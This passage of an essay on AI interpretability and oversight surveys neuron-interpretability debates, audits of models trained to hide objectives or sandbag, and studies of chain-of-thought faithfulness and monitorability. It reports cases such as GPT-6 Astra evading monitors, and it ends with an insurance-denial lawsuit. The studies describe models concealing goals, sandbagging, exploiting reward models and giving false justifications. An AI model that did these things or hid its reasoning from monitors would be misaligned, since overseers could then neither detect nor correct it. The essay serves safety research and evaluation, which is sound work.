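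Cammarata's retraining experiments are probably better evidence than either of these reinterpretations. If superposition were the explanation, neurons in a smaller network should mix more unrelated things. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the smaller ones had coarser concepts instead, such as one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had neurons for particular kinds of car. He also changed the architecture while keeping the size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret before the changes, and 99–100% were afterward. If others can reproduce this, some of the opacity was a side effect of design choices, and developers could choose designs that are easier to interpret.

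In language models, Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to neurons that begin responding to related patterns during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Sometimes the confusion comes from what the observer doesn't know. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata's account of a neuron that fired mostly at "pr" but also at some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found more "pr" words.

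### Counting the readable neurons

The shares of neurons that people can interpret drew the most attention. The earliest figures come from a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes how GPT-4 wrote and scored an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an early language model. The table compares four counts.

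| Source | Model | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-2 | Explanation scores at least 0.8 | Over 1,000 neurons (about 0.3%) |
| Cammarata, on the same project | GPT-2 | The project's most generous measure | About 1.7% |
| Hindustan Times, on Cammarata's new work | GPT-2 XL | One main meaning | About 70% of a random sample of 500 |
| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | One main job per neuron pole | About 90% |

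As thezvi points out, the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. The 90% figure is for Qwen3-32B, a newer and much larger model. It also counts neuron poles, as Cammarata judges a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. A neuron that means one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative would count as two successes. The 1.7% and 70% figures are for the same model but come from different tests.

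For a random sample of 500, the 70% figure has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 74%. Across the whole network, that means about 92,000 neurons lack a single main meaning, give or take 12,000. Not all of these are unreadable, because a neuron with two related meanings would also be counted. In Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 7% of poles have two related jobs and that only 2–4% are not yet understood.

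The choice of test could change the result by more than sampling error does. Cammarata says that his percentages depend on how many weak activations he includes and on what he counts as one thing. For the sets he examined most closely, he puts the share that are not arbitrary mixtures at about 97% when he counts only strong activations. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks this standard is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic to Nanda, who considers the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". A stricter judge could get a much lower figure than 70% from the same 500 neurons.

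### Descriptions that make predictions

We can test a description of a neuron by checking whether it predicts what the neuron will do, without settling the argument about what counts as a single meaning. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried this on the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. AI agents experimented on the model's neurons and wrote a short description of each one they studied. Another model then used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a given passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

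In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model worse at predicting text, and then filled in activations simulated from the description alone. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They could also use the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and vague descriptions would be of little use for either task.

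However, 95% accuracy is less useful for predicting rare events. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the predictions are wrong 5% of the time whether it fires or not. In 100,000 passages, the description would correctly predict 95 of the 100 firings but would also produce about 5,000 false alarms. Anyone trying to anticipate a rare and dangerous behaviour would have to sort through false alarms like these.

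Tigges and colleagues also found that most activations hardly affect how well the model predicts text. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, with many groups of neurons called experts, and it sends each token to only a few of them. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in these experts to zero, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. People trying to understand the model can therefore concentrate on the strongest activations. But the loss is an average over ordinary text. If a model did something harmful at one token in ten million, that behaviour could depend on the weak activations, even though removing them would barely change the average.

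It is also unclear how far the result extends to larger models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families where the group compared conventional models, though by a factor of only 1.4 in one of them. Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8% of activations in the model they studied, but inneratom-ai point out that this figure leaves out an expert that is always on. With that expert included, the same procedure keeps about 18%.

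Other researchers have found more support for reading neurons directly. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron fires both at a question about a password-cracking tool and at a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The link is that the neuron contributes "John" in both cases, since the tool is called John the Ripper. An automated description that covered only when the neuron fires did not mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but that these neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact.

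### From single neurons to combinations

Nanda's other objection would still apply if every neuron had a clear label. The Hindustan Times reports his worry that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. In a deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Labels aren't enough because a neuron's contribution to the model's behaviour depends on what else is active.

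The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of neurons. A network with n neurons has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, or about 47 billion for GPT-2 XL. Examining one pair every second would take a person about 1,500 years. GPT-2 XL also has nearly 5 quadrillion groups of three. Most of these combinations probably do nothing interesting, but someone has to find the ones that do. Examining only the neurons that matter for a particular token helps less in large models. According to inneratom-ai, the smallest Gemma 3 model has about 98 million pairs of such neurons per token, and the largest has about 41 billion.

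Researchers can explain a particular behaviour without examining every pair of neurons, by tracing the behaviour back to the neurons that caused it. Arora, Wu and colleagues did this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) and found that a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. A hundred neurons form only 4,950 pairs, which a team with good tools could investigate. Arora, Wu and colleagues also found that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do, so researchers can trace a circuit without first building a second model.

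But this method has to start from a behaviour that someone has observed. An engineer who sees a model give a wrong diagnosis can trace the circuit behind it, which may help her correct the fault. She cannot do the same for a harmful plan that the model has never acted on, because she doesn't know what to trace. Proponents of the elimination view care most about this kind of fault, since waiting for it to appear could be disastrous.

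Ruling out such a fault requires showing that it is absent from the whole network, which checking a sample of neurons can't do. If researchers examined 500 random neurons in GPT-2 XL and found nothing suspicious, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.6% of the neurons are suspicious, which still allows for more than 1,800. Checking all 307,200 would remove the sampling problem, but the descriptions of the neurons might still be incomplete, and a harmful plan might involve only neurons that look harmless individually.

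Cammarata replies, in passages that thezvi quotes, that each neuron's explanation constrains the explanations of its neighbours, so the work gets easier as more neurons are explained. Understanding a whole network might then be easier than extracting one vague concept such as deception from a mass of unknown neurons. These constraints would plausibly expose ordinary mistakes, because a wrong explanation would eventually conflict with those around it. It is less clear that they would help with a rare combination of neurons whose explanations are all correct. Cammarata himself considers it highly speculative that the neuron-by-neuron approach might be most of what interpretability needs.

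### How much reliability to ask for

A complete map of a network would be very valuable. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* imagines developers using one to turn down the parts of a model that produce deception, and to watch the model at work as if through a near-perfect brain scan. But it also quotes the interpretability researcher Chris Olah's warning that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

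Amodei grants that interpretability is not all-or-nothing, and he asks for less than a complete understanding of a network. In an April 2025 essay, he set Anthropic the goal of making interpretability able to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He chose an early date because he thought extremely capable systems might arrive in 2026 or 2027.

Meeting this goal means finding errors, which doesn't require anyone to explain every step from input to output. A tool that detects most problems raises d, the chance in the expected-loss formula that someone identifies an error in time. A defender of the tolerance view could therefore accept the goal and fund the research.

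Nanda replied in May 2025 with an essay called *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, which disputes the argument that only interpretability can make advanced AI safe. He agrees that outside testing cannot reliably rule out deception. But he points out that no current interpretability method is highly reliable either, and that it is very hard to prove from the inside that a model contains no deception. He says that people who reject outside tests as unreliable but accept unreliable internal ones are making an isolated demand for rigour, meaning they apply a strict standard only to the methods they already doubt. He later edited the essay to acknowledge that Amodei's claim was weaker than the one he had attacked.

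After that correction, the two men disagree less than their titles suggest. Nanda thinks interpretability is worth pursuing as one layer of protection among several. Its value then depends on whether it catches faults that the other layers miss. Suppose outside tests miss 20% of serious faults and internal checks miss 30%. If the misses are independent, 6% escape both. If the internal checks tend to miss the same faults as the outside tests, as many as 20% could escape, in which case the internal checks would add nothing.

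Nanda's argument is more damaging to the strict form of the elimination view. If delegation is safe only when people fully understand the system, and nobody can show that their understanding is complete, then no high-stakes delegation to a neural network is safe. A defender could reply that people only need to understand the system well enough, but she would have to say how much is enough. The natural answer is enough to keep serious errors below some rate. That standard is reliability, so she should also accept evidence of it from outside tests.

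Research from late 2026 weakens one reason for pessimism, since superposition may be less of an obstacle than most researchers believed. It doesn't solve the problem of proving an absence, and although there has been some progress, it doesn't show that Anthropic will reach its goal for 2027. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that individual neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. When they examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, they found that most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Testing these models only by asking them questions could easily have missed this.

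Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Anthropic already uses probes, small models that recognise particular concepts in a larger model's activations, to flag trouble before an answer reaches the user. Booth also describes a Goodfire technique that uses probes during training to discourage cheating, but researchers had tested it only on models about 1/300th the size of the most advanced ones. In recent months, large models had hacked a company and interfered with government data without their creators noticing in time, which suggests that developers were not yet detecting most problems reliably.

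Nobody can calculate what share of problems these tools detect, because nobody has a list of all the problems in a real model. Researchers can estimate the share by planting faults in a model and counting how many an auditor finds, though faults that arise naturally may be harder to find than planted ones.

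## What partial access adds: audits for planted objectives and written reasoning

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues published the best-known experiment with planted faults, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it, and asked four teams of researchers to investigate. The teams did not know the objective or how the model had been trained. None of them could follow the model's steps from input to output, but some had far more access to the model than others, so the experiment gives some idea of how much partial access helps.

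### Planting an objective and looking for it

The objective involved reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. A reward model can make systematic errors, such as preferring answers with some irrelevant feature. Marks and colleagues trained the language model on documents describing a list of such errors, then trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited other errors on the list, although nobody had rewarded it for those. This suggests it had learned a general aim, to do whatever reward models score highly, rather than a few separate habits. Further training made it less likely to reveal the aim when asked.

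Three of the teams had the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the objective. Between them, they used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to get past the concealment, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it did not find the objective.

A plausible explanation is that the model had learned to conceal its aim in conversation, which was all this team had to work with, but with only one team in this position we can't rule out bad luck or less skill. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that a team with a sparse autoencoder was the fastest. Its one member in New York finished before the members on the Pacific coast had started their working day, so the Pacific coast members formed a separate team, which did less well. Nanda regards the result as one of interpretability's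 best successes, but the difference between these colleagues suggests that a lot also depended on who did the audit.

We can't tell from the game how much the internal tools contributed and how much the training data did, because the successful teams had both and the unsuccessful team had neither. Searching the training data reduces training opacity, whereas a sparse autoencoder reduces inference opacity.

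Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes an AI agent that could chat with the same model, use interpretability tools and search the training data by meaning. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it settled too early on a wrong hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to finding the objective. In one example, the agent used interpretability to hypothesise that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by checking the model's answers.

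The data search probably worked as well as it did because Marks and colleagues had planted the objective by adding documents that described the reward models' errors to the training data, and a good search could find those documents. A fault that arises naturally may have no such documents. For example, the misleading asthma pattern in the pneumonia data existed only across many patients, so a search for a single record that stated it would have found nothing.

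### Larger audits

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger sample than one model with one objective. It contains 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them. One model flatters its users, another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and another fakes solutions to programming problems it can't solve. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to reveal the behaviour, using a stronger method for half of them.

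The investigator was again an AI agent, so Sheshadri and colleagues could repeat each audit 16 times. Each run ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any was right. The table gives some of the results across all the models. In the three most successful set-ups, a helper model wrote many varied prompts for the investigator.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Reads or changes the model's internals | Successful runs |
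|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text, with a helper | No | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message, with a helper | No | 53.2% |
| The model continues an answer already begun, with a helper | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | No | 30.9% |
| Adjusting activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The best tools used only the model's inputs and outputs, but they required more control over the input than an ordinary chat window allows, and without the helper they were no better than chat. Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training. On models with the stronger concealment training, they made the investigator slightly less successful. Adjusting activations towards honesty hindered the investigator because the adjusted models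 often reported faults they did not have, which it then wasted time pursuing.

This seems to conflict with the lesson of the Marks game, but the investigators there were human experts, who may be better at using internal evidence than the fairly small model that Sheshadri and colleagues used. For the model that faked programming solutions, a sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems. Despite this good clue, the investigating model asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues think such failures may become less common as agents improve. On present evidence, though, internal access is one useful source of clues among several, and it isn't reliably the best.

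Success rates also varied widely between behaviours. With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 60 of 64 runs at identifying models that withhold information to protect animals, but in only 17 of 64 at identifying models that agree with users even when the users are wrong. An auditor who keeps missing a certain kind of fault will probably miss it again, so repeating an audit helps less than the average success rate suggests.

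Anthropic had also built an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person had to review the many transcripts it flagged. A commenter on the post noted that the missed behaviours included faked test results and deliberately poor research, which the commenter considered among the more dangerous. If audits tend to miss the worst faults, a detection rate of 70% overstates how much harm they prevent.

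### False alarms

Sheshadri and colleagues did not penalise the investigator for its nine or more wrong guesses. Wrong guesses matter in practice because somebody has to investigate each one, and a developer who keeps getting false alarms may start to ignore them. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, designed an audit that counted false alarms. A model sandbags when it performs worse on a test than it could, which is dangerous if the test is meant to show whether the model can do something harmful.

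One team produced five models, of which two sandbagged and three were harmless. The harmless ones could have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors. A second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and applying probes to the models' activations. It correctly identified one of the sandbagging models, but missed the other and wrongly accused all three harmless ones.

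The probes did better than the outside methods, and correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbagging models on many tasks. But they also reacted to the harmless models' odd habits, and the auditors couldn't reliably tell which readings to trust. A general difficulty with partial access is that a tool that shows part of a computation can be right and still not help much if its users don't know when it is right.

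The auditors then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They still classified only two of the five correctly, but they found that training on a single correct demonstration of a test question restored full performance in every sandbagging model. The training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it didn't reliably show which ones had been sandbagging. But a developer can apply it to every model before testing, so it is sometimes possible to correct sandbagging without identifying which models do it. Taylor and colleagues warn that models trained to underperform in this artificial way may be easier to correct than models that sandbag for reasons of their own.

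### What a clean audit shows

The auditors in these experiments usually knew there was something to find. In a real audit nobody knows whether there is, and someone has to decide when to stop looking.

Suppose 10% of new models have a hidden fault, and an audit finds it 58% of the time, as the best tool in AuditBench did. If follow-up tests eliminate every false lead and the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model has a fault falls from 10% to about 4.5%. For the hardest group of models in AuditBench, the average success rate was 22.2%, and a clean audit at that rate would reduce the chance only to about 8%. Such an audit is worth doing, but it falls far short of ruling out a fault.

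Natural faults may also be easier or harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that their training was narrow, which changes a small and fairly readable part of a model. A fault that developed gradually during ordinary training could be spread more widely and so be harder to find. But Taylor and colleagues think their models may have been harder to catch than models that sandbag by accident, because their makers were trying to fool the auditors. Nobody yet knows which effect is larger, so we shouldn't treat any of the success rates as the value of d for real models.

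### The text a model writes before it answers

Audits examine a model from time to time, but many language models also provide a partial view whenever they run, by writing out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. If this text reveals a bad plan before the model carries it out, a monitor can block the action or ask a person to review it. The detection lag might then be a few seconds, and the error might do no harm.

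Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only if the text contains the information the monitor needs. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). The researchers also rewarded models for using hints, and these models mentioned them in less than 2% of cases. The rewarded hints pointed to wrong answers, and the models often gave false justifications for choosing those answers, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026).

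Young repeated the basic test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six types of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model, and training method and model family predicted this rate better than size did. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who sees only the answer misses most of them.

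These percentages depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young notes that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Exame also reports a criticism by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who showed that a hint can influence the written steps even when the text doesn't mention it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that the hint test had classified as unfaithful counted as faithful on other measures.

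Tests without hints also reveal the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that gave the same answer to logically contradictory questions and justified it with different reasoning each time. Models trained to produce long chains of thought were more faithful, but not entirely so.

A monitor needs to catch the cases that matter for safety, which doesn't require a complete account of the model's reasoning. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful hints less than 2% of the time. Averaging over both kinds of hints would make the model's written reasoning seem much less useful to a safety monitor than it was. However, the experiment tested only one model on 445 logic puzzles, so the pattern may not hold generally.

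### Why the text is useful and why that may not last

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons why the chain of thought might reveal misbehaviour. Models have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, and they tend to write it out even when they don't have to.

The second reason comes from the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all advanced language models. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. If a calculation needs more consecutive steps than there are layers, the model has to write an intermediate result as text and read it back at the first layer. A person multiplying two long numbers on paper does something similar. A plan that requires long reasoning should therefore leave some trace in the text.

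This is a stronger basis for monitoring than habit, because a change in training could remove a habit. But Korbak and colleagues caution that the argument shows only that *some* of the reasoning must appear in the text, not that the incriminating part must, or that people will be able to understand it. It also doesn't apply to harmful actions that need little reasoning, such as deleting a company's database, which may take a single command.

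Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity to monitor models' written reasoning fragile because it depends on how developers build and train models today. Training that rewards only results could make the reasoning less readable, and training that rewards reasoning for looking good could make it less informative about how the model reached its decision. New architectures might also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure how well their models can be monitored, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to deploy a model. More than 40 researchers signed the paper, including several from competing companies.

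### Measuring how much monitors can see

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well we can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The evidence can include the system's actions and outputs as well as its chain of thought, so a model can be monitorable even if its written reasoning is incomplete.

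Researchers have tried several ways to measure how well a model's written reasoning can be monitored. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) has another language model grade the text for legibility, roughly whether a reader can follow it, and coverage, roughly whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Other tests check whether a monitor can draw the right conclusions from the text. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) uses a set of these evaluations by Guan and colleagues. In one type, researchers change the input, see whether the model's behaviour changes, and ask whether a monitor can work out what changed in the reasoning. In another, they set problems with only a few possible solution paths, so they can check the monitor's findings against a known set. DiffusionGemma, which produces text differently from the standard Gemma model,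 was about as monitorable as Gemma even though it wrote less, so a new architecture doesn't necessarily make monitoring harder.

The results for the most capable models were worse. In March 2026, OpenAI had published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. This is good because a model that can't control its written reasoning can't easily keep things out of it. Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI deliberately pushed Astra to avoid detection, it could sandbag without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them on sabotage tasks too.

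OpenAI says its evidence that Astra could evade monitors comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to do so. It also found no sign of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text, so the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which would fit Korbak and colleagues' argument. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a passage in the model's system card (a report on its safety tests) reporting that monitorability also decreased in the standard evaluations. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card's description of the decrease as "substantial".

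OpenAI also reports that Astra behaved better than Sol, receiving about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But the number of flags depends on the detection rate d as well as the error rate p, and OpenAI's own results suggest that d may have fallen. In an invented example where d fell from 0.8 to 0.5, half as many flags would mean that p had fallen by only 20%. The effect would be smaller if the flags depended mainly on Astra's actions, but a fall in flags is weak evidence of better behaviour when a model has also become harder to monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now includes a related warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

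One possible cause of the decline is architectural. Fortune (2026) describes reports that Astra does part of its reasoning in a form other than natural language. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues replied that the company had limited the extent of this, and accused the publication that broke the story of causing undue alarm. A later OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), examined causes more systematically. It found that better basic training and some changes in architecture improved what models could do without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text from other models could both increase a model's control over what it wrote. Measures of these two abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but Pachocki and his co-authors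 expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

Outside testers have reached a similar conclusion. Drawing on AISI's tests of unreleased models, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

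### When more information makes a monitor worse

A monitor can miss more violations when it sees the chain of thought as well as the actions. Exame describes an AISI test in which, in a security simulation, one OpenAI model reviewed records where GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought.

In the formula, d fell from 0.81 to 0.49. If people correct 90% of the errors that the monitor identifies, the share of all errors left uncorrected rises from about 27% to about 56%. Nobody has published the number of records or an explanation, so it is hard to know how far the result generalises. The reasoning may have made the violations look justified. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports other research suggesting that monitoring can fail when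 the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. Similarly, in medicine, explanations sometimes made doctors more likely to defer to a machine's mistake.

AISI also suggests that models from the same family may share blind spots, which testers could guard against by using a monitor from a different company. But OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process full chains of thought only with OpenAI's own models, which AISI says made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. Partial access is less useful to independent testers if the developer decides which tools they can use.

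The written reasoning is still useful. Exame also mentions experiments in which reading it helped monitors find problems that they missed when they saw only the actions. Evaluators can also use it to learn about their own tests. In a November study, OpenAI counted how often six models wrote that they suspected they were in a test. They did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions it examined. Someone who looked only at the models' actions might never have discovered these suspicions. Models that suspect a test may behave differently in it, which is a good reason not to take the test's results at face value.

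A monitor should probably use the chain of thought to flag additional cases, but not to clear cases where the actions look suspicious. It could first judge the actions alone, then read the reasoning, and flag the case if either is concerning. This would catch every violation that judging the actions alone would catch, but it would also produce more false alarms.

### Whose tool is it?

Audits and chains of thought each let people see a little more of an AI system, and in that sense they are steps towards full transparency, as supporters of the elimination view might say. But neither provides the understanding of the system's internals that this view requires. The first team to find the hidden objective learned one important fact about the model but did not understand how it worked. Reading a chain of thought doesn't amount to understanding the network either, since the text may leave out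 what actually determined the answer.

Partial access can help people find errors, sometimes before they cause harm. That makes it a tool of the tolerance view, and its value depends on how many serious errors it catches that other methods miss. By this standard, looking inside is sometimes very valuable, as it seems to have been in the Marks game, and sometimes worse than not looking. Nanda already treats interpretability as one layer of protection among several, and OpenAI seems to be moving in this direction too. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) summarises a December article in which OpenAI recommends combining fixed tests, monitoring of real use and audits by AI agents, because together they provide better evidence than any one alone.

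The decline in monitorability gives supporters of the elimination view a good argument, because one of the easiest ways to find errors in time is becoming less reliable as models become more capable. OpenAI's researchers call monitorability a core pillar of their safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. If monitorability declines and nothing replaces it, a company that keeps delegating the same tasks accepts more risk than before, even if its model makes fewer errors.

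But the company may be able to use the model without understanding the whole network if it relies more on records of what the model did, limits what the model can access, or delegates only tasks whose errors people can reverse. Which of these is enough depends on how much harm an error could cause. In the AISI simulation, a monitor that saw only actions missed about one violation in five. That miss rate might be acceptable for an agent that drafts invoices for a person to approve, but not for one that can shut down a power grid.

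## Insurance denials and rules for how much to delegate

In the audits and monitoring experiments, researchers looked for errors. But when a health insurer wrongly refuses to pay for care, the patient usually has to notice and object, and she may be 90 years old with a broken leg. A US lawsuit over a tool called nH Predict is a good test of how well the tolerance view works when finding errors depends on patients like her.

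### A forecast of how long patients need care

Medicare Advantage plans are privately run alternatives to Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. They cover post-acute care, the nursing and rehabilitation that many patients need after leaving hospital. A tool called nH Predict forecasts how many days of this care a patient should need. Its developer, naviHealth, has belonged to UnitedHealth Group since 2020. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, the tool compares each new patient with about six million others in a database.

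Such a forecast can be accurate on average but wrong for many individuals. If similar patients needed 19 days on average, some may have needed 30. The database may also have a problem like the one in the asthma case. If it records how long earlier patients stayed, some of those stays may have ended because the patient's insurer stopped paying.

Gene Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In November 2023 his family and another family sued. They allege that the company used nH Predict to override doctors and cut off care that patients still needed.

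The company denies this. In CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*, a naviHealth spokesperson says the tool is only a guide to the help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms. UnitedHealthcare says that only medical directors make these decisions.

Even if a doctor signs every denial, her review protects patients only if she is free to disagree with the forecast. HEALTH CARE un-covered, which is critical of the industry, reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If that is right, human reviewers probably caught fewer errors than the official procedure suggests.

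UnitedHealthcare's denial rates rose after the purchase. In October 2024 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that the company's denial rate for admission to skilled nursing facilities had more than doubled within two years. A letter from two senators (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2026) repeats this finding and gives the 2022 rate as 12.6%. The company's denial rate for all post-acute care rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022, according to a summary in the records of the North Dakota Legislature (2025).

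This is fairly weak evidence against nH Predict itself. A higher denial rate could mean more wrong denials, or fewer approvals of unnecessary care. The Senate's figures cover requests to admit patients, while the lawsuit is mainly about ending the stays of patients already in care. The 22.7% denial rate also includes rehabilitation facilities and long-term hospitals, and naviHealth told the court that it doesn't use nH Predict for either. If that's true, something else caused any increase in denials at those facilities.

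### What happens to 100,000 denials

Medicare Advantage patients can appeal, which makes the decisions contestable, meaning that the person affected can challenge a decision and get it changed (European law also provides rights of this kind). The plaintiffs allege that about 90% of appeals against these denials succeed, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders ever appeal. They call the 90% an error rate in their complaint, but it is the share of appealed denials that were reversed.

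If both figures are right and apply to 100,000 denials, patients appeal about 200 of them and win about 180 of those appeals, so about 99,820 denials stand.

Given these numbers, the error rate among the 100,000 denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. It would be 0.18% (180 denials) if each reversal corrected a real error and all the other denials were right, and 99.98% (99,980 denials) if only the 20 upheld on appeal were right.

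We could apply the 90% figure to the denials that nobody appealed only if patients appealed at random, which is unlikely. Patients with a strong case, or with a nurse in the family, are more likely to appeal, so the remaining denials may contain a smaller share of errors. But the sickest patients may be too weak to appeal, and their denials may include some of the worst errors.

An insurer may also reverse a denial for reasons unrelated to whether the denial was right. Skilled Nursing News' *Lawsuit Against UnitedHealth Over AI-Based Denials of Post-Acute Care Moves Ahead* (2025) reports that the plaintiffs accuse UnitedHealth of approving any appeal that reaches the late stages so that nobody ever exhausts the appeals process. The company had asked the judge to dismiss the case because the plaintiffs hadn't completed that process. If the accusation is true, some reversals reflect the company's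 legal strategy, and the reversal rate is not a reliable measure of how many denials were wrong.

We don't need to know the error rate to see that appeals on this scale correct very little.

| Share of denials that are wrong | Wrong denials | Corrected on appeal, at most | Share of wrong denials corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 180 | 3.6% |
| 20% | 20,000 | 180 | 0.9% |
| 90% | 90,000 | 180 | 0.2% |

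Even if only 5% of the denials were wrong, at least 4,820 patients would have to pay for care their insurer owed them or go without it. In the invented example with 10,000 tasks, people corrected 85.5% of the errors, compared with at most 3.6% here.

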